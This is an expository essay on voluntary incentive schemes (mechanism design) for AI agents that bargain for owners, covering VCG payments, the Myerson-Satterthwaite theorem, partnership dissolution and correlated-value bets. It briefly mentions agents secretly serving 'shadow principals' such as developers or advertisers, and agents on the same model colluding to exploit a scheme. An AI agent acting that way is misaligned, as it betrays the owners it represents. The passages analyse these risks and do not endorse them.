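# Voluntary incentive schemes for self-interested AI agents: what they can and cannot achieve

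## What it means for a scheme to be voluntary

A voluntary incentive scheme is a set of rules that turns several participants' reports or actions into a joint decision and a set of payments, and that each participant is free to refuse. Economists call such rules a mechanism and their study mechanism design. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960 by treating markets and other institutions as systems for exchanging messages. In 1972 he added the idea that people send true messages only when it is in their interest. He also proved that in a standard exchange economy, no scheme can all at once make honesty everyone's best strategy, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and achieve every possible mutual gain. Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for this work, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) briefly recounts what followed.

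The same questions now arise for AI agents, which here means AI systems that bargain, buy or choose on behalf of an owner, who may be a person or a firm. Only the owner's payoff counts. Owners often want incompatible things, and in many markets nobody has the authority to impose a rule on all of them. So it matters whether a scheme that every owner would freely let its agent join can still produce the best outcome for the owners as a group.

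Most of the theory assumes that each agent faithfully serves one owner. But Stocker and Lehr (2025) argue in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that an agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or an advertiser, without the owner noticing. The definitions below leave out this possibility because voluntary schemes have problems even when every agent is loyal.

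### A ban that raises the total and hurts one owner

Before agents can bargain, their owners have to decide which agents to deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this decision as a game of its own. In their example, two owners negotiate a contract through agents. Owner 1 chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. Owner 2 faces the same choice and also decides whether to give its agent a market-price tool. The two agents produce a joint surplus, the owners divide it according to bargaining strength, and each owner pays for its own agent. The resulting payoffs, with owner 1's first, are:

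| | Owner 1: strong model | Owner 1: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 2: strong model | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Owner 2: cheap model | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Owner 2: strong model and tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Owner 2: cheap model and tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

In every row, owner 1 does better with the cheap model. In both columns, owner 2 does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each owner therefore has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other does, and they end at (3.90, 3.90), a total of 7.80. These strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone.

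If the platform that hosts the negotiation bans the tool, both owners still pick the cheap model, but the payoffs become (4.62, 3.85) and the total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. The total rises because the tool costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the joint surplus. Without a ban, owner 2 buys it anyway because it also shifts 0.72 of surplus from owner 1 to owner 2, which leaves owner 2 ahead by 0.05.

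Owner 2 still loses that 0.05 under the ban, and would refuse the ban if its consent were needed. Madmon and Tennenholtz judge the ban by the total, although they acknowledge that mediation can leave a stakeholder worse off. Among possible remedies, they mention a requirement that nobody lose, which the ban alone does not meet.

A payment from owner 1 to owner 2 can make the ban acceptable to both. Owner 1 gains 0.72 from the ban and owner 2 needs at least 0.05 to accept it, so both would agree to any payment between those amounts. A payment of 0.40, for instance, gives payoffs of (4.22, 4.25). Economists call such a transfer a side payment when one participant makes a binding promise to pay another if a stated outcome occurs.

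All this assumes that both owners know the numbers. Suppose only owner 2 knows what the tool is worth to it. If owner 1 offers to cover whatever loss owner 2 reports, up to 0.72, owner 2 will report 0.72 and take the entire gain. That may be unfair, but the ban still goes through. If owner 2 doesn't know owner 1's gain either, the deal can fail. Suppose owner 2's true loss is 0.05 but it claims 0.60. The claim is profitable if owner 1's gain is 0.72, but if the gain is only 0.50, owner 1 will refuse, even though a deal could have benefited both. Owner 1 is also tempted to understate its gain.

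The payoffs in the table are invented, but Madmon and Tennenholtz built a second version of the game from records of 13 language models bargaining with one another in GLEE, a benchmark of economic games. Limiting both owners to Google's Gemini models, minus one older model, raised the equilibrium total by about 11 percent. Allowing that older model as well added an equilibrium whose total was lower than with no restriction. The models in GLEE are well behind those now in use, so the percentage means little today. The more useful finding is that the effect of a restriction can depend on whether it allows a single model.

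An owner also has reason to ask who will hold the power to ban and how they will use it later. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses the same benchmark to study a regulator who resets a market's rules whenever a new model comes out. In one bargaining case, the release changed the two sides' payoffs from 0.49 and 0.50 to 0.52 and 0.46, although neither side ended up using the new model. The regulator had changed the rules because one side would have used the new model under the old ones. When a regulator sought fairness in bargaining, 25.0 percent of the releases that helped one side and hurt the other followed this pattern. The share was 40.6 percent when the regulator could also ban one model.

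### Four properties of a scheme

Owner *i* attaches a value *v<sub>i</sub>(o)* to each possible outcome *o* and makes a payment *p<sub>i</sub>*, which is negative if it receives money. Its payoff is *v<sub>i</sub>(o) − p<sub>i</sub>*. An owner's private information, or type, is what it alone knows about its own values.

A scheme is *efficient* if it always selects the outcome with the highest sum of values. Payments between owners cancel out in that sum, so the ban is efficient with or without a transfer.

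A scheme is *incentive compatible* if reporting truthfully is each participant's best strategy. The strong version, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, requires truthful reporting to be best whatever the others report. The Bayesian version requires only that it be best on average, given the participant's beliefs about the others' private information and assuming the others also report truthfully. Bayesian schemes are easier to build, but they depend on those beliefs being right.

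Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, shows how a fair-looking scheme can fail even the Bayesian test. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, and each thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between them. A seller with a value of $0 who reports it honestly sells at either $50 or $10, for an expected profit of $30. If the same seller claims $80, it sells only to the $100 buyer, but at $90, which raises its expected profit to $45, so it lies. A buyer with a value of $100 has the same incentive to claim $20. When both lie, the mediator recommends no trade, even though the buyer values the object at $100 more than the seller does.

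*Budget balance* means that the scheme never needs outside money. In its strong form, the payments sum to zero, so whatever one owner pays, other owners receive. In its weak form, the scheme may also collect a surplus.

The formal name for voluntariness is *individual rationality*. It requires that joining leave each participant at least as well off as its outside option, which is what it gets by staying out. For owner 2, the outside option is 3.90. It can differ by type of owner, because one whose agent profits greatly from the tool gives up more by agreeing to the ban.

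### When an owner gives its consent

An owner can compare a scheme with its outside option using only what it knows at the time, so individual rationality comes in three strengths. Suppose owner 2 loses 0.05 from the ban on half of its contracts and 0.55 on the other half, and owner 1 offers 0.40 each time.

Consent is *ex ante* if owner 2 decides before it knows which kind of contract is coming. It then expects to lose 0.30 and receive 0.40, so it signs. Consent is *interim* if owner 2 can decide after seeing its own contract but before learning anything about owner 1. It will then refuse whenever its loss is 0.55, which is wasteful because the ban would still have brought 0.72 to owner 1. Larson's lecture slides, *Mechanism Design*, explain the distinction in terms of exit, with the interim requirement allowing participants to withdraw once they know their own type.

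The strictest requirement applies *ex post*, when everything is known. Suppose the transfer now depends on owner 1's trading volume, which owner 2 learns only after joining, and is equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.45. Owner 2 joins because the expected transfer of 0.575 exceeds its loss of 0.55. Half the time, though, it ends up 0.10 worse off and would leave if it still could. A scheme that is individually rational ex post never leaves a participant worse off for having joined, so it also passes the two weaker tests.

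Which test applies depends partly on how owners set up their agents. An owner who accepts a platform's terms for a year consents ex ante, while one whose agent decides contract by contract consents at the interim stage. If the agent can cancel after seeing the result, only the ex post test is enough.

Parties can achieve more by agreeing to a scheme before they learn their private information. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, reviews arguments that such early agreement lets parties do as well as incentives permit. Parties who already have the information can be at a disadvantage because bargaining over the scheme leaks some of it. An owner that readily accepts an offer of 0.40, for example, reveals that its loss is less than 0.40. Crawford also found at least one set of rules for negotiating over schemes under which parties who agree late do just as well as those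 who agree early. But Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, had already given an example of a scheme that was efficient once incentives were taken into account, yet that everyone involved might still vote to reject.

### The revelation principle

Owners could bargain through sealed bids, twenty rounds of counter-offers, or a free conversation between two language models. There are too many such procedures to examine one by one in search of one that works, but the revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s, makes this search unnecessary. For any equilibrium of any scheme, there is a direct scheme with the same outcomes, in which participants only report their private information. Reporting truthfully is an equilibrium of the direct scheme and produces those outcomes.

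The proof starts with each owner's equilibrium strategy in the original scheme, which gives a move for every type the owner might have. The new scheme puts a program between the owners and the original scheme. Each owner reports its type to the program, which makes the move that an owner of that type would have made. An owner who lies gets another type's move, but that move was already open to it in the original scheme and it preferred a different one, so it gains nothing by lying. Truth-telling is therefore dominant in the new scheme if the original strategies were dominant, and a Bayesian equilibrium if they were only a Bayesian equilibrium.

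A dissertation chapter titled *Mechanism Design* compares the added program to eBay's proxy bidders, which take a maximum price from the user and bid for them. An AI agent that learns its owner's true values and then bargains as well as possible is the same kind of program. The owner has no reason to deceive the agent, though the agent may have good reason to deceive the other side.

The truthful direct scheme gives the same payoffs as the scheme it replaces, so an owner who would have joined the original will join the replacement. Therefore, if an impossibility theorem rules out a set of properties for truthful direct schemes, it also rules them out for any haggling protocol. Myerson extended this revelation principle to actions that a mediator cannot observe, which would include secretly switching a forbidden tool back on.

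The principle applies only to participants who optimize perfectly, and language models do not always do so. It also preserves one chosen equilibrium of the original scheme without ruling out others in the new one, so the owners may end up in a worse equilibrium even when a truthful one exists.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

One family of schemes achieves both efficiency and dominant-strategy truthfulness. Its best-known member, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, works as follows. Every owner reports its value for each outcome, and the scheme selects the outcome with the highest reported total. Each owner then pays the harm that its presence does to the others:

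*payment by owner i = (the others' total value in the outcome that would be best without i) − (the others' total value in the chosen outcome)*

In a second-price auction, three agents bid their true values of 10, 7 and 4 for a single item, and the first agent wins. Without it, the second agent would have received an item it values at 7, so the winner pays 7 and gains 3. The losers pay nothing.

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for each owner. An owner's payoff is its own value for the chosen outcome, plus the value the others report for that outcome, minus an amount that the owner's report cannot affect. If the owner reports truthfully, the scheme chooses the outcome that maximizes the sum of the first two terms, so a false report cannot increase its payoff.

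The rule can make an owner worse off for taking part, as the tool ban shows. Compared with no ban, the ban is worth 0.72 to owner 1 and −0.05 to owner 2, so the scheme adopts it. Owner 1 pays 0.05 for the harm to owner 2, because there would be no ban without owner 1. Owner 2 pays and receives nothing, because the ban would be adopted even without it, and it ends at 3.85, which is 0.05 less than with no ban. The platform cannot fix this by giving owner 2 the 0.05 it collected from owner 1, because that amount equals the loss owner 2 reports, and owner 2 would then exaggerate its loss.

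The *Mechanism Design* chapter states that VCG is guaranteed to be individually rational ex post if a participant's presence never removes an option and no participant dislikes an outcome that the scheme would choose without that participant. Owner 2 dislikes the ban, so the guarantee does not apply.

Suppose owner 2 has a veto, so no ban is possible unless owner 2 takes part. Owner 1 then gains 0.72 from owner 2's participation. The formula now gives owner 2 a payment of −0.72, so owner 2 receives 0.72. Owner 1 still pays 0.05. Both owners report truthfully and come out 0.67 ahead, but the platform takes in 0.05 and pays out 0.72.

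| Arrangement | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Platform | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 3.90 | 3.90 | 0 | Total is too low |
| Ban, no payment | 4.62 | 3.85 | 0 | Owner 2 refuses |
| Ban, side payment of 0.40 | 4.22 | 4.25 | 0 | Price depends on knowing both values |
| VCG, platform can impose the ban | 4.57 | 3.85 | +0.05 | Owner 2 refuses |
| VCG, owner 2 has a veto | 4.57 | 4.57 | −0.67 | Someone must cover the deficit |

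The shortfall of 0.67 is as large as the net gain from the ban. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, in general, no scheme combines efficiency, dominant-strategy truthfulness and strong budget balance. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet got around this in 1979 by requiring only Bayesian truthfulness. In their scheme, an owner's payment depends on the effect its report is expected to have on the others, instead of the actual effect, and the budget balances. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that some participants, once they know their own type, would prefer not to take part, so the scheme works only where participation is mandatory. For a buyer and a seller with private values, Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under broad conditions no scheme can be efficient, truthful, balanced and voluntary at the interim stage.

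### Three different obstacles

Private information is one of the things that can keep owners from the best outcome. It can do so even when courts enforce every promise, because the owners cannot agree on a price without learning each other's values, and each has reason to misstate their own.

Even owners who know everything about each other can miss an outcome they both prefer if they cannot make binding promises. In the table of payoffs, they would get (3.91, 4.23) if both deployed strong models and left the tool alone. Both prefer this to (3.90, 3.90) and would promise to do it. But owner 1 could then get 4.84 by switching to the cheap model, and owner 2 could get 5.04 by switching to the cheap model with the tool. Unless their promises are binding, they return to (3.90, 3.90). The side payment for the ban has the same weakness, because once owner 2 has been paid, it gains another 0.05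 by turning the tool back on.

The remaining obstacle arises when an agreement also benefits firms that stay out of it. If owner 2 gives up its tool in all negotiations, every other firm that bargains with it gains, including firms that paid nothing. Each firm may therefore prefer to let the others pay, which economists call free riding. This makes individual rationality harder to satisfy, because a firm's outside option is now the agreement going ahead without it, rather than no agreement at all. If a platform could switch the tool off only in negotiations with firms that had paid, the benefit would be excludable, meaning that the platform could withhold it from firms that do not join.

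## What is proved for two traders with private information

The clearest results about private information concern a market with one seller, who owns an object, and one buyer, who may want it. The object could be a data set, an hour of computing time or a contract, and each trader could send an AI agent to negotiate. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no voluntary scheme can secure every worthwhile trade in such a market unless an outsider subsidizes the scheme.

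### The theorem

Giving up the object costs the seller *c*, and getting it is worth *v* to the buyer. Trade is worthwhile whenever *v* exceeds *c*, and the gain is then *v − c*. The theorem assumes that:

- each trader knows its own number and regards the other's as a random draw from a known range, independent of its own;
- every number in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that trade is worthwhile;
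- both traders are risk-neutral, and the object's worth to them does not depend on how much money they have;
- the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays;
- each trader may refuse to take part once it knows its own number but not the other's.

Under these assumptions, no scheme has an equilibrium in which the object is traded exactly when *v* exceeds *c*. By the revelation principle, this result applies to every bargaining procedure. It holds even when honesty is required only in the Bayesian sense, so the stricter requirement of dominant strategies cannot help.

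The impossibility result depends on the assumption that every number in the range is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, each with equal probability. Trade is worthwhile only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3. A fixed price of 2 ensures that this trade happens, and neither trader has a reason to lie. But if every cost between 1 and 4 and every value between 0 and 3 has even a small chance of occurring, no scheme is fully efficient.

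### Why honesty costs more than the trade is worth

The proof begins with what a scheme must leave to the seller to keep it honest. Take a seller with a cost of 0.40 who considers reporting 0.41. It would receive the same money as a seller whose cost really is 0.41, and it would save 0.01 each time it sold. To prevent this lie, the scheme must make the 0.40 seller better off than the 0.41 seller by at least 0.01 times the probability that the 0.41 seller sells. The 0.41 seller's temptation to report 0.40 sets a matching upper limit. As the steps get smaller the two limits meet, so the seller's expected payoff *U* falls, as its cost rises, at a rate equal to its probability of selling:

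*U(c) = U(highest cost) + the sum, over all costs t from c to the highest, of the probability that a seller with cost t sells*

That sum (an integral) is the seller's information rent. It depends only on the cases in which trade happens, so no choice of prices can reduce it. The buyer has a similar rent, which grows with how much it values the good.

Now suppose that both numbers range from 0 to 1 and that trade happens exactly when the buyer's value is above the seller's cost. Adding up the probability that a seller with cost *t* sells, for every *t* from *c* to 1, gives the entire expected gain from trade for a seller with cost *c*. The same calculation for the buyer also gives the entire gain. Honesty therefore requires that each trader receive, on average, the whole gain from trade, so together they must receive twice what the trade creates.

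The shortfall is the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible. If *F(t)* is the probability that the seller's cost is below *t*, and *G(t)* the probability that the buyer's value is below *t*, the shortfall is the integral of *F(t)(1 − G(t))* over the range where costs and values overlap. It equals the whole expected gain from trade unless some costs lie below every possible value or some values lie above every possible cost, in which case it is smaller but never zero.

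Under the VCG rule, the platform has to fund the full gain from each trade. The buyer pays the seller's cost, because that is the harm its purchase does to the seller, and the seller receives the buyer's value. If the cost is 0.3 and the value is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.7, and the platform has to supply the other 0.4.

### How much a voluntary scheme can save

Suppose all costs and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Trade is worthwhile half the time and gains 1/3 on average when it is, so the expected gain is 1/6. Under efficient trade, the seller's rent is *(1 − c)²/2* and the buyer's is *v²/2*. Each averages 1/6, so the two rents total 1/3, and an efficient scheme such as VCG runs an expected deficit of 1/6.

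Without a subsidy, not every worthwhile trade can happen. Letting a buyer with value *v* trade leaves more rent to every buyer with a higher value, so *v* counts as only *2v − 1* toward the budget. For the same reason, a seller's cost *c* counts as *2c*. The budget balances only if *2v − 1* is at least *2c* on average over all trades. This requires an average gain per trade of at least 1/2, but the average is only 1/3 when every worthwhile trade happens.

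The best trades to give up are those with the smallest gains. If the object changes hands only when *v − c* is at least *g*, the average gain per trade is *(1 + 2g)/3*, which reaches 1/2 when *g* is 1/4. Trade then takes place with probability 9/32, and the expected gain is 9/64, or 84 percent of the full gain. The scheme loses the least valuable 44 percent of the worthwhile trades.

A familiar procedure reaches this limit. The seller and the buyer each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Splitting the difference this way made both sides lie in Myerson's mediator example, and they exaggerate here too. Myerson and Satterthwaite take from work by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson an equilibrium in which a seller with cost *c* asks for *2c/3 + 1/4* and a buyer with value *v* offers *2v/3 + 1/12*. With a cost of 0.3 and a value of 0.5, the seller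 asks for 0.45 and the buyer offers 0.42, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. Still, no equilibrium of any other voluntary, balanced procedure does better on average.

Simpler procedures lose somewhat more, as a direct calculation for the same uniform case shows:

| Procedure | Trade takes place when | Expected gain | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with a subsidy of 1/6 | *v > c* | 1/6 | 100% |
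| Best voluntary, balanced scheme | *v − c ≥ 1/4* | 9/64 | 84% |
| Seller makes one final offer | *v ≥ (1 + c)/2* | 1/8 | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c ≤ 1/2 ≤ v* | 1/8 | 75% |
| Profit-maximizing broker | *v − c ≥ 1/2* | 1/12 | 50% |

The fixed price yields less than the best scheme but is still worth considering, because each agent only has to say yes or no, honesty is a dominant strategy, and neither owner can regret joining. The best scheme achieves its higher yield only if both agents play one particular equilibrium of a game that also has worse ones.

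The 84 percent figure applies to the uniform case. Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved in 2022 that, for any distribution, a voluntary, balanced scheme can capture at least 1/8.23 of the full gain. In their scheme, a coin toss decides which trader makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Yumou Fei then raised the guarantee for this scheme to 1/3.15, or about 32 percent. Fixed prices have no such guarantee, because for some distributions every fixed price misses nearly all of the gain. Liad Blumrosen and Yehonatan Mizrahi had already shown that no voluntary, balanced scheme can guarantee more than 2/*e*, about 74 percent, for every distribution.

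The theorem rules out a scheme that always captures all the gains from trade, but two agents with ordinary uncertainty about each other may still capture most of them. The loss shrinks quickly when several buyers and sellers compete. Owners who want the remaining gains have to arrange the trade so that one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold.

### Consent before the values are known

If both owners sign before they learn their own numbers, full efficiency is possible without outside money. The scheme is due to Kenneth Arrow and, independently, to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. In the uniform case it works as follows:

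1. Both owners commit to the scheme, then learn their numbers and report them.
2. The object changes hands if *v* exceeds *c*.
3. The seller is credited with *(1 − c²)/2*, the value that buyers would get on average from a seller with that cost.
4. The buyer is charged *v²/2*, the cost that sellers would bear on average in serving a buyer with that value.
5. The buyer pays the seller the sum of these two amounts minus 1/4, a constant that splits the expected gain equally.

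The payment is therefore *1/4 + (v² − c²)/2*. If the seller's cost is 0.2 and the buyer's value is 0.6, the buyer pays 0.41 for the object, so the seller gains 0.21 and the buyer gains 0.19. If the cost is 0.8 instead, they don't trade, but the buyer still pays the seller 0.11.

Each trader maximizes its expected payoff by reporting honestly. A seller with cost *c* who reports *r* has an expected payoff of *(1 − r²)/2 − c(1 − r)* plus an amount it cannot influence, and this is highest when *r* equals *c*. The same reasoning applies to the buyer.

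Before learning its cost or value, each owner expects to gain 1/12. Afterwards, a seller with cost *c* expects to gain *(1 − c)²/2 − 1/12*, and a buyer with value *v* expects to gain *v²/2 − 1/12*. Sellers with costs above 0.59 and buyers with values below 0.41 expect a loss and would want to leave. They make up 41 percent of each side. The seller with the highest cost and the buyer with the lowest value each expect to lose 1/12, and these two losses add up to the 1/6 shortfall.

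Owners of AI agents could meet the condition with a year-long agreement if they give up the right to cancel individual deals and their costs and values vary from deal to deal. A seller that already knows its costs are always high will not sign.

The scheme also needs a correct estimate of the distribution. Suppose its designer assumes that buyers' values are uniform, when in fact each is the higher of two uniform draws. The probability of a sale at a report of *r* is then *1 − r²*, and the seller's payoff becomes *(1 − r²)(1/2 − c)* plus an amount the seller cannot influence. A seller does best to report 0 if its cost is below 1/2 and 1 if its cost is higher. An agent with good data on past deals would discover this quickly.

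### Outside money, and what a platform must know

A subsidy solves the problem but is expensive. In the uniform case, it raises the expected gain from 9/64 to 1/6, an increase of 0.026, and costs 0.167, more than six times as much. The traders receive the money, so it isn't wasted, but whoever provides it needs a reason beyond the increased gain. The platform could recover the subsidy by charging each owner 1/12 in advance, but the scheme would then again depend on owners consenting before the values are known.

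A platform that controls the only channel for trade may prefer to earn money from it. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, in the uniform case, a broker who maximizes profit allows trade only when the gain is at least 1/2. The broker buys the object for *v − 1/2* and sells it for *c + 1/2*. This loses half of the possible gain, and the broker keeps half of the rest.

Better information can replace the subsidy. In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) asks how much a designer must know to achieve efficiency, voluntary participation and dominant-strategy honesty together. The setting is a joint decision with a status quo, such as whether to ban the market-price tool in the example from Madmon and Tennenholtz. For two owners, knowing the largest possible joint gain to within a factor of two is enough. The designer does not need to know who gains,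 or how much each owner gains or loses.

The scheme starts from a number *r* such that the joint gain lies between *r/2* and *r*. It adopts the best option if the reported joint gain is at least *r/2*. VCG-style payments then leave each owner with the joint gain minus *r/2*. The tool ban is worth 0.72 to owner 1 and −0.05 to owner 2, a joint gain of 0.67. With *r* = 0.80, owner 1 pays 0.45 and owner 2 receives 0.32, so each gains 0.27 and the platform keeps the remaining 0.13. Owner 2 now agrees to the ban, and neither owner can profit from a false report.

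The two owners never do worse than under the status quo, even if the platform's estimate is wrong. With *r* = 0.50 the platform loses 0.17, and with *r* = 1.50 it wrongly rejects the ban. A platform that wants to avoid deficits, or that profits from the surplus, therefore has a reason to choose a high *r* at the owners' expense. To make the payments sum to zero, the platform must know the joint gain exactly. Nakamura proves that these requirements are minimal, in the sense that widening the range of gains that goes with any given *r* makes the properties incompatible again.

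For AI agents, this may be the most practical of the escapes. A platform often has records of similar deals and might also obtain verified disclosures. But a factor of two is demanding when many potential deals are worth almost nothing. If the platform estimates *r* from the same agents' earlier reports, the agents also have a reason to understate their values, because a lower *r* leaves more for both of them.

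### Shared ownership

The theorem's result depends on the seller owning everything at the start. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who jointly own an asset and want to give all of it to whoever values it most. When the partners' values come independently from the same distribution, a voluntary, balanced scheme can always achieve this if they own equal shares, but never if one person owns the whole asset and the others are buyers.

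The two cases differ because different traders are hardest to persuade to take part. In a sale, they are the seller with the highest cost and the buyer with the lowest value. In a partnership, the hardest to persuade is a partner in the middle, who expects to sell about as much as it buys. Such a partner has little reason to overstate or understate its value, so it needs little rent.

Two partners with uniform values can dissolve their partnership efficiently if the squares of their shares add up to no more than 2/3, which means neither can own more than about 79 percent. If one partner owns 100 percent, they are short by 1/6, the same as in the sale.

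The scheme for equal partners is a simple auction. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other the difference between the bids. In the uniform case, a partner with value *w* bids *w²/2*. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the bids are 0.32 and 0.18, and the winner pays 0.14. The loser receives that for a half share it values at 0.30. Joining was the right choice given what it knew at the time, but it would now cancel if it could, so a right to cancel after seeing the result would undo the scheme.

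Partners with unequal shares also need side payments in advance. Cramton and colleagues see it as a drawback that these payments depend on the distribution of values, which the designer may know less well than the partners do. Another difficulty arises when one partner's information affects what the asset is worth to the other, as when only one of them has tested a data set. Moldovanu surveys this case in *How to Dissolve a Partnership* and finds that unequal information then becomes a major obstacle, whereas with purely private values the main one is unequal shares.

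Owners of AI agents could use joint ownership when they acquire something together, such as reserved computing capacity. Making an existing sole owner a partner doesn't help once each trader privately knows its own value for the asset, because selling a half share is itself a sale between two traders with private information.

#### Why a mediator matters

The auction needs someone neutral to collect the bids. Thereze and Vaidya (2025), in *Delegated Contracting*, study a setting without one. One partner proposes a menu of contracts, and the other picks from it or declines. A rule-maker can restrict the menus but cannot communicate with the responding partner.

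The proposer's choice of menu can reveal its value to the responder, so the responder's choice must be its best option, and better than walking away, whatever the proposer's value is. Thereze and Vaidya prove that an outcome is possible without a mediator if and only if a mediator could achieve it while also meeting this stricter condition for the responder.

For partnerships, efficient dissolution becomes impossible however the shares are divided. A proposer that values the asset at zero must always sell, and the price has to be zero for every possible responder to buy, so proposers with low values get almost nothing for their shares. In the uniform case, the only candidate scheme gives a proposer with value *w* a payoff of *w²/2*. With equal shares, the proposer's half is worth *w/2* to it, which is more for any *w* between 0 and 1, so practically every proposer would refuse.

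Efficiency can return if a partial stake is worth less than its proportional share, for example because only a majority owner controls the firm. Even then, it can be better to let the smaller partner propose. Two AI agents that only exchange offers resemble the case without a mediator. A neutral program that takes confidential reports from both could act as the mediator, provided that neither owner can read the other's report before submitting its own.

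#### Two assets instead of one

Many negotiations cover several assets, so it also matters whether the assets are worth more together than separately. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two owners and two different assets. Each owner privately knows how much it values each asset separately and both together.

| | One owner starts with both | Each owner starts with one |
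|---|---|---|
| Assets worth more together | Impossible | Possible for some distributions |
| Assets worth less together | Possible for some distributions | Impossible |

Suppose two firms each hold one of two patents, and neither patent alone is ever worth more than 10 to its holder. If the pair is worth more than 20 to one firm, that firm can pay the other enough to sell, even after both receive their information rents. If the patents are substitutes, each firm wants to be paid as if its own patent had its highest possible value, but the buyer gains relatively little from a second one.

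The possibility in the lower left cell requires the unusual condition that holding both assets is sometimes worse than holding one, as when each patent carries an unavoidable maintenance fee. This cannot happen if an owner can discard an asset at no cost. When the two assets are identical, efficiency is impossible if one trader owns both, but can be possible if each owns one, whether the units are substitutes or complements. Dividing ownership therefore does not always make efficiency possible, and a platform would need to know how owning one asset affects the value of the other before recommending it.

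### Correlated information

Owners in the same market often have related values. In theory, this can remove the problem entirely, because owners with different values then expect different reports from the other owner, and a designer can exploit that difference with bets on those reports. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) explains the method and its main weakness with an example in which two people decide whether to pay for something that benefits both.

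Suppose the item is a shared tool that costs 0.75, and each of the two owners values it at 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the values are independent, no voluntary scheme that covers its expected costs can always buy the tool when at least one owner values it at 1. Now suppose instead that each owner believes the other's value matches its own with probability 2/3. A VCG-type scheme then gives a high-value owner an expected payoff of 2/3 and a low-value owner −1/6, so the low-value owner refuses to take part.

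The designer then adds a bet. Each owner receives 1 if the other reports a low value and pays 1.5 if the other reports a high one. A low-value owner expects to win 1/6 from the bet, while a high-value owner expects to lose 2/3. Both types now expect a net gain of zero, so they are willing to join. An owner's report doesn't affect its own bet, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. The scheme collects the whole expected surplus of 0.5, which it could return in fixed amounts.

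Neeman objects that the bet separates owners by their beliefs, which works only if an owner's beliefs reveal its value. An owner may see the same strong demand as everyone else and still have no use for the tool, perhaps because it already has one. Such an owner has the same beliefs as a high-value owner despite its low value. If such owners exist, the designer can no longer extract all the rents and free riding returns, though the loss is small if they are rare.

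In practice, a weaker correlation requires larger bets, and owners who have limited funds or dislike risk will eventually refuse them. The bets also give owners a reason to collude. In the example, two high-value owners who report honestly each end up with −0.5. If both claim a low value, they do without the tool, but each collects 0.75 from the scheme. Agents that run on the same model or can talk privately might find this arrangement fairly easily.

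### Attitudes to risk and uncertainty

Rodney Garratt and Marek Pycia have shown that trade can be efficient, voluntary and balanced when traders are risk-averse, or when the object's worth to them depends on their wealth. This is relevant to a small firm negotiating its largest contract of the year, but offers little to a large company whose agents make thousands of minor purchases, because the company is close to risk-neutral on each one. The designer would also need to know the owners' attitudes to risk, which they could also misreport.

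*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) proposes publishing a menu of payment rules in advance and letting an outside event select one after the reports are in. In a second-price auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, the winner normally pays 6 and the platform keeps it. Under rule A, the winner pays 6 and each loser receives 3. Under rule B, nobody pays. Both rules balance the budget. If every bidder judges the menu by the rule that is worst for it, the winner still assumes it will pay 6 and the losers still assume they will receive nothing, so their incentives are the same as in the original auction.

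The main theorem applies only to schemes that never run a deficit, so it cannot repair VCG in the two-trader sale, where the platform loses money on every trade. Odahara gives special examples that repair a deficit, but one of them is in effect a money pump that exploits the participants' disagreement about how likely each rule is.

Even for auctions, AI agents fit the assumptions poorly. An agent that maximizes expected profit would consider all the possible rules, not only the worst one. If the bidder with a value of 6 is sure that the winner will bid more than 8, it could bid 8, still lose, and raise its possible rebate from 3 to 4 at no cost. Agents that trade repeatedly could also learn how often each rule comes up. Once everyone knows the exact frequencies, the method works only for payment rules that already balance.

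### Many deals at once

Two owners who expect to make many similar deals can link them, so that what each owner reports in one deal limits what they can report in the others. In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed giving each participant a quota of reports. In Myerson's mediator example, where the seller values an object at $0 or $80 and the buyer at $100 or $20, the scheme would require each side to report each of its two values exactly 50 times over 100 deals.

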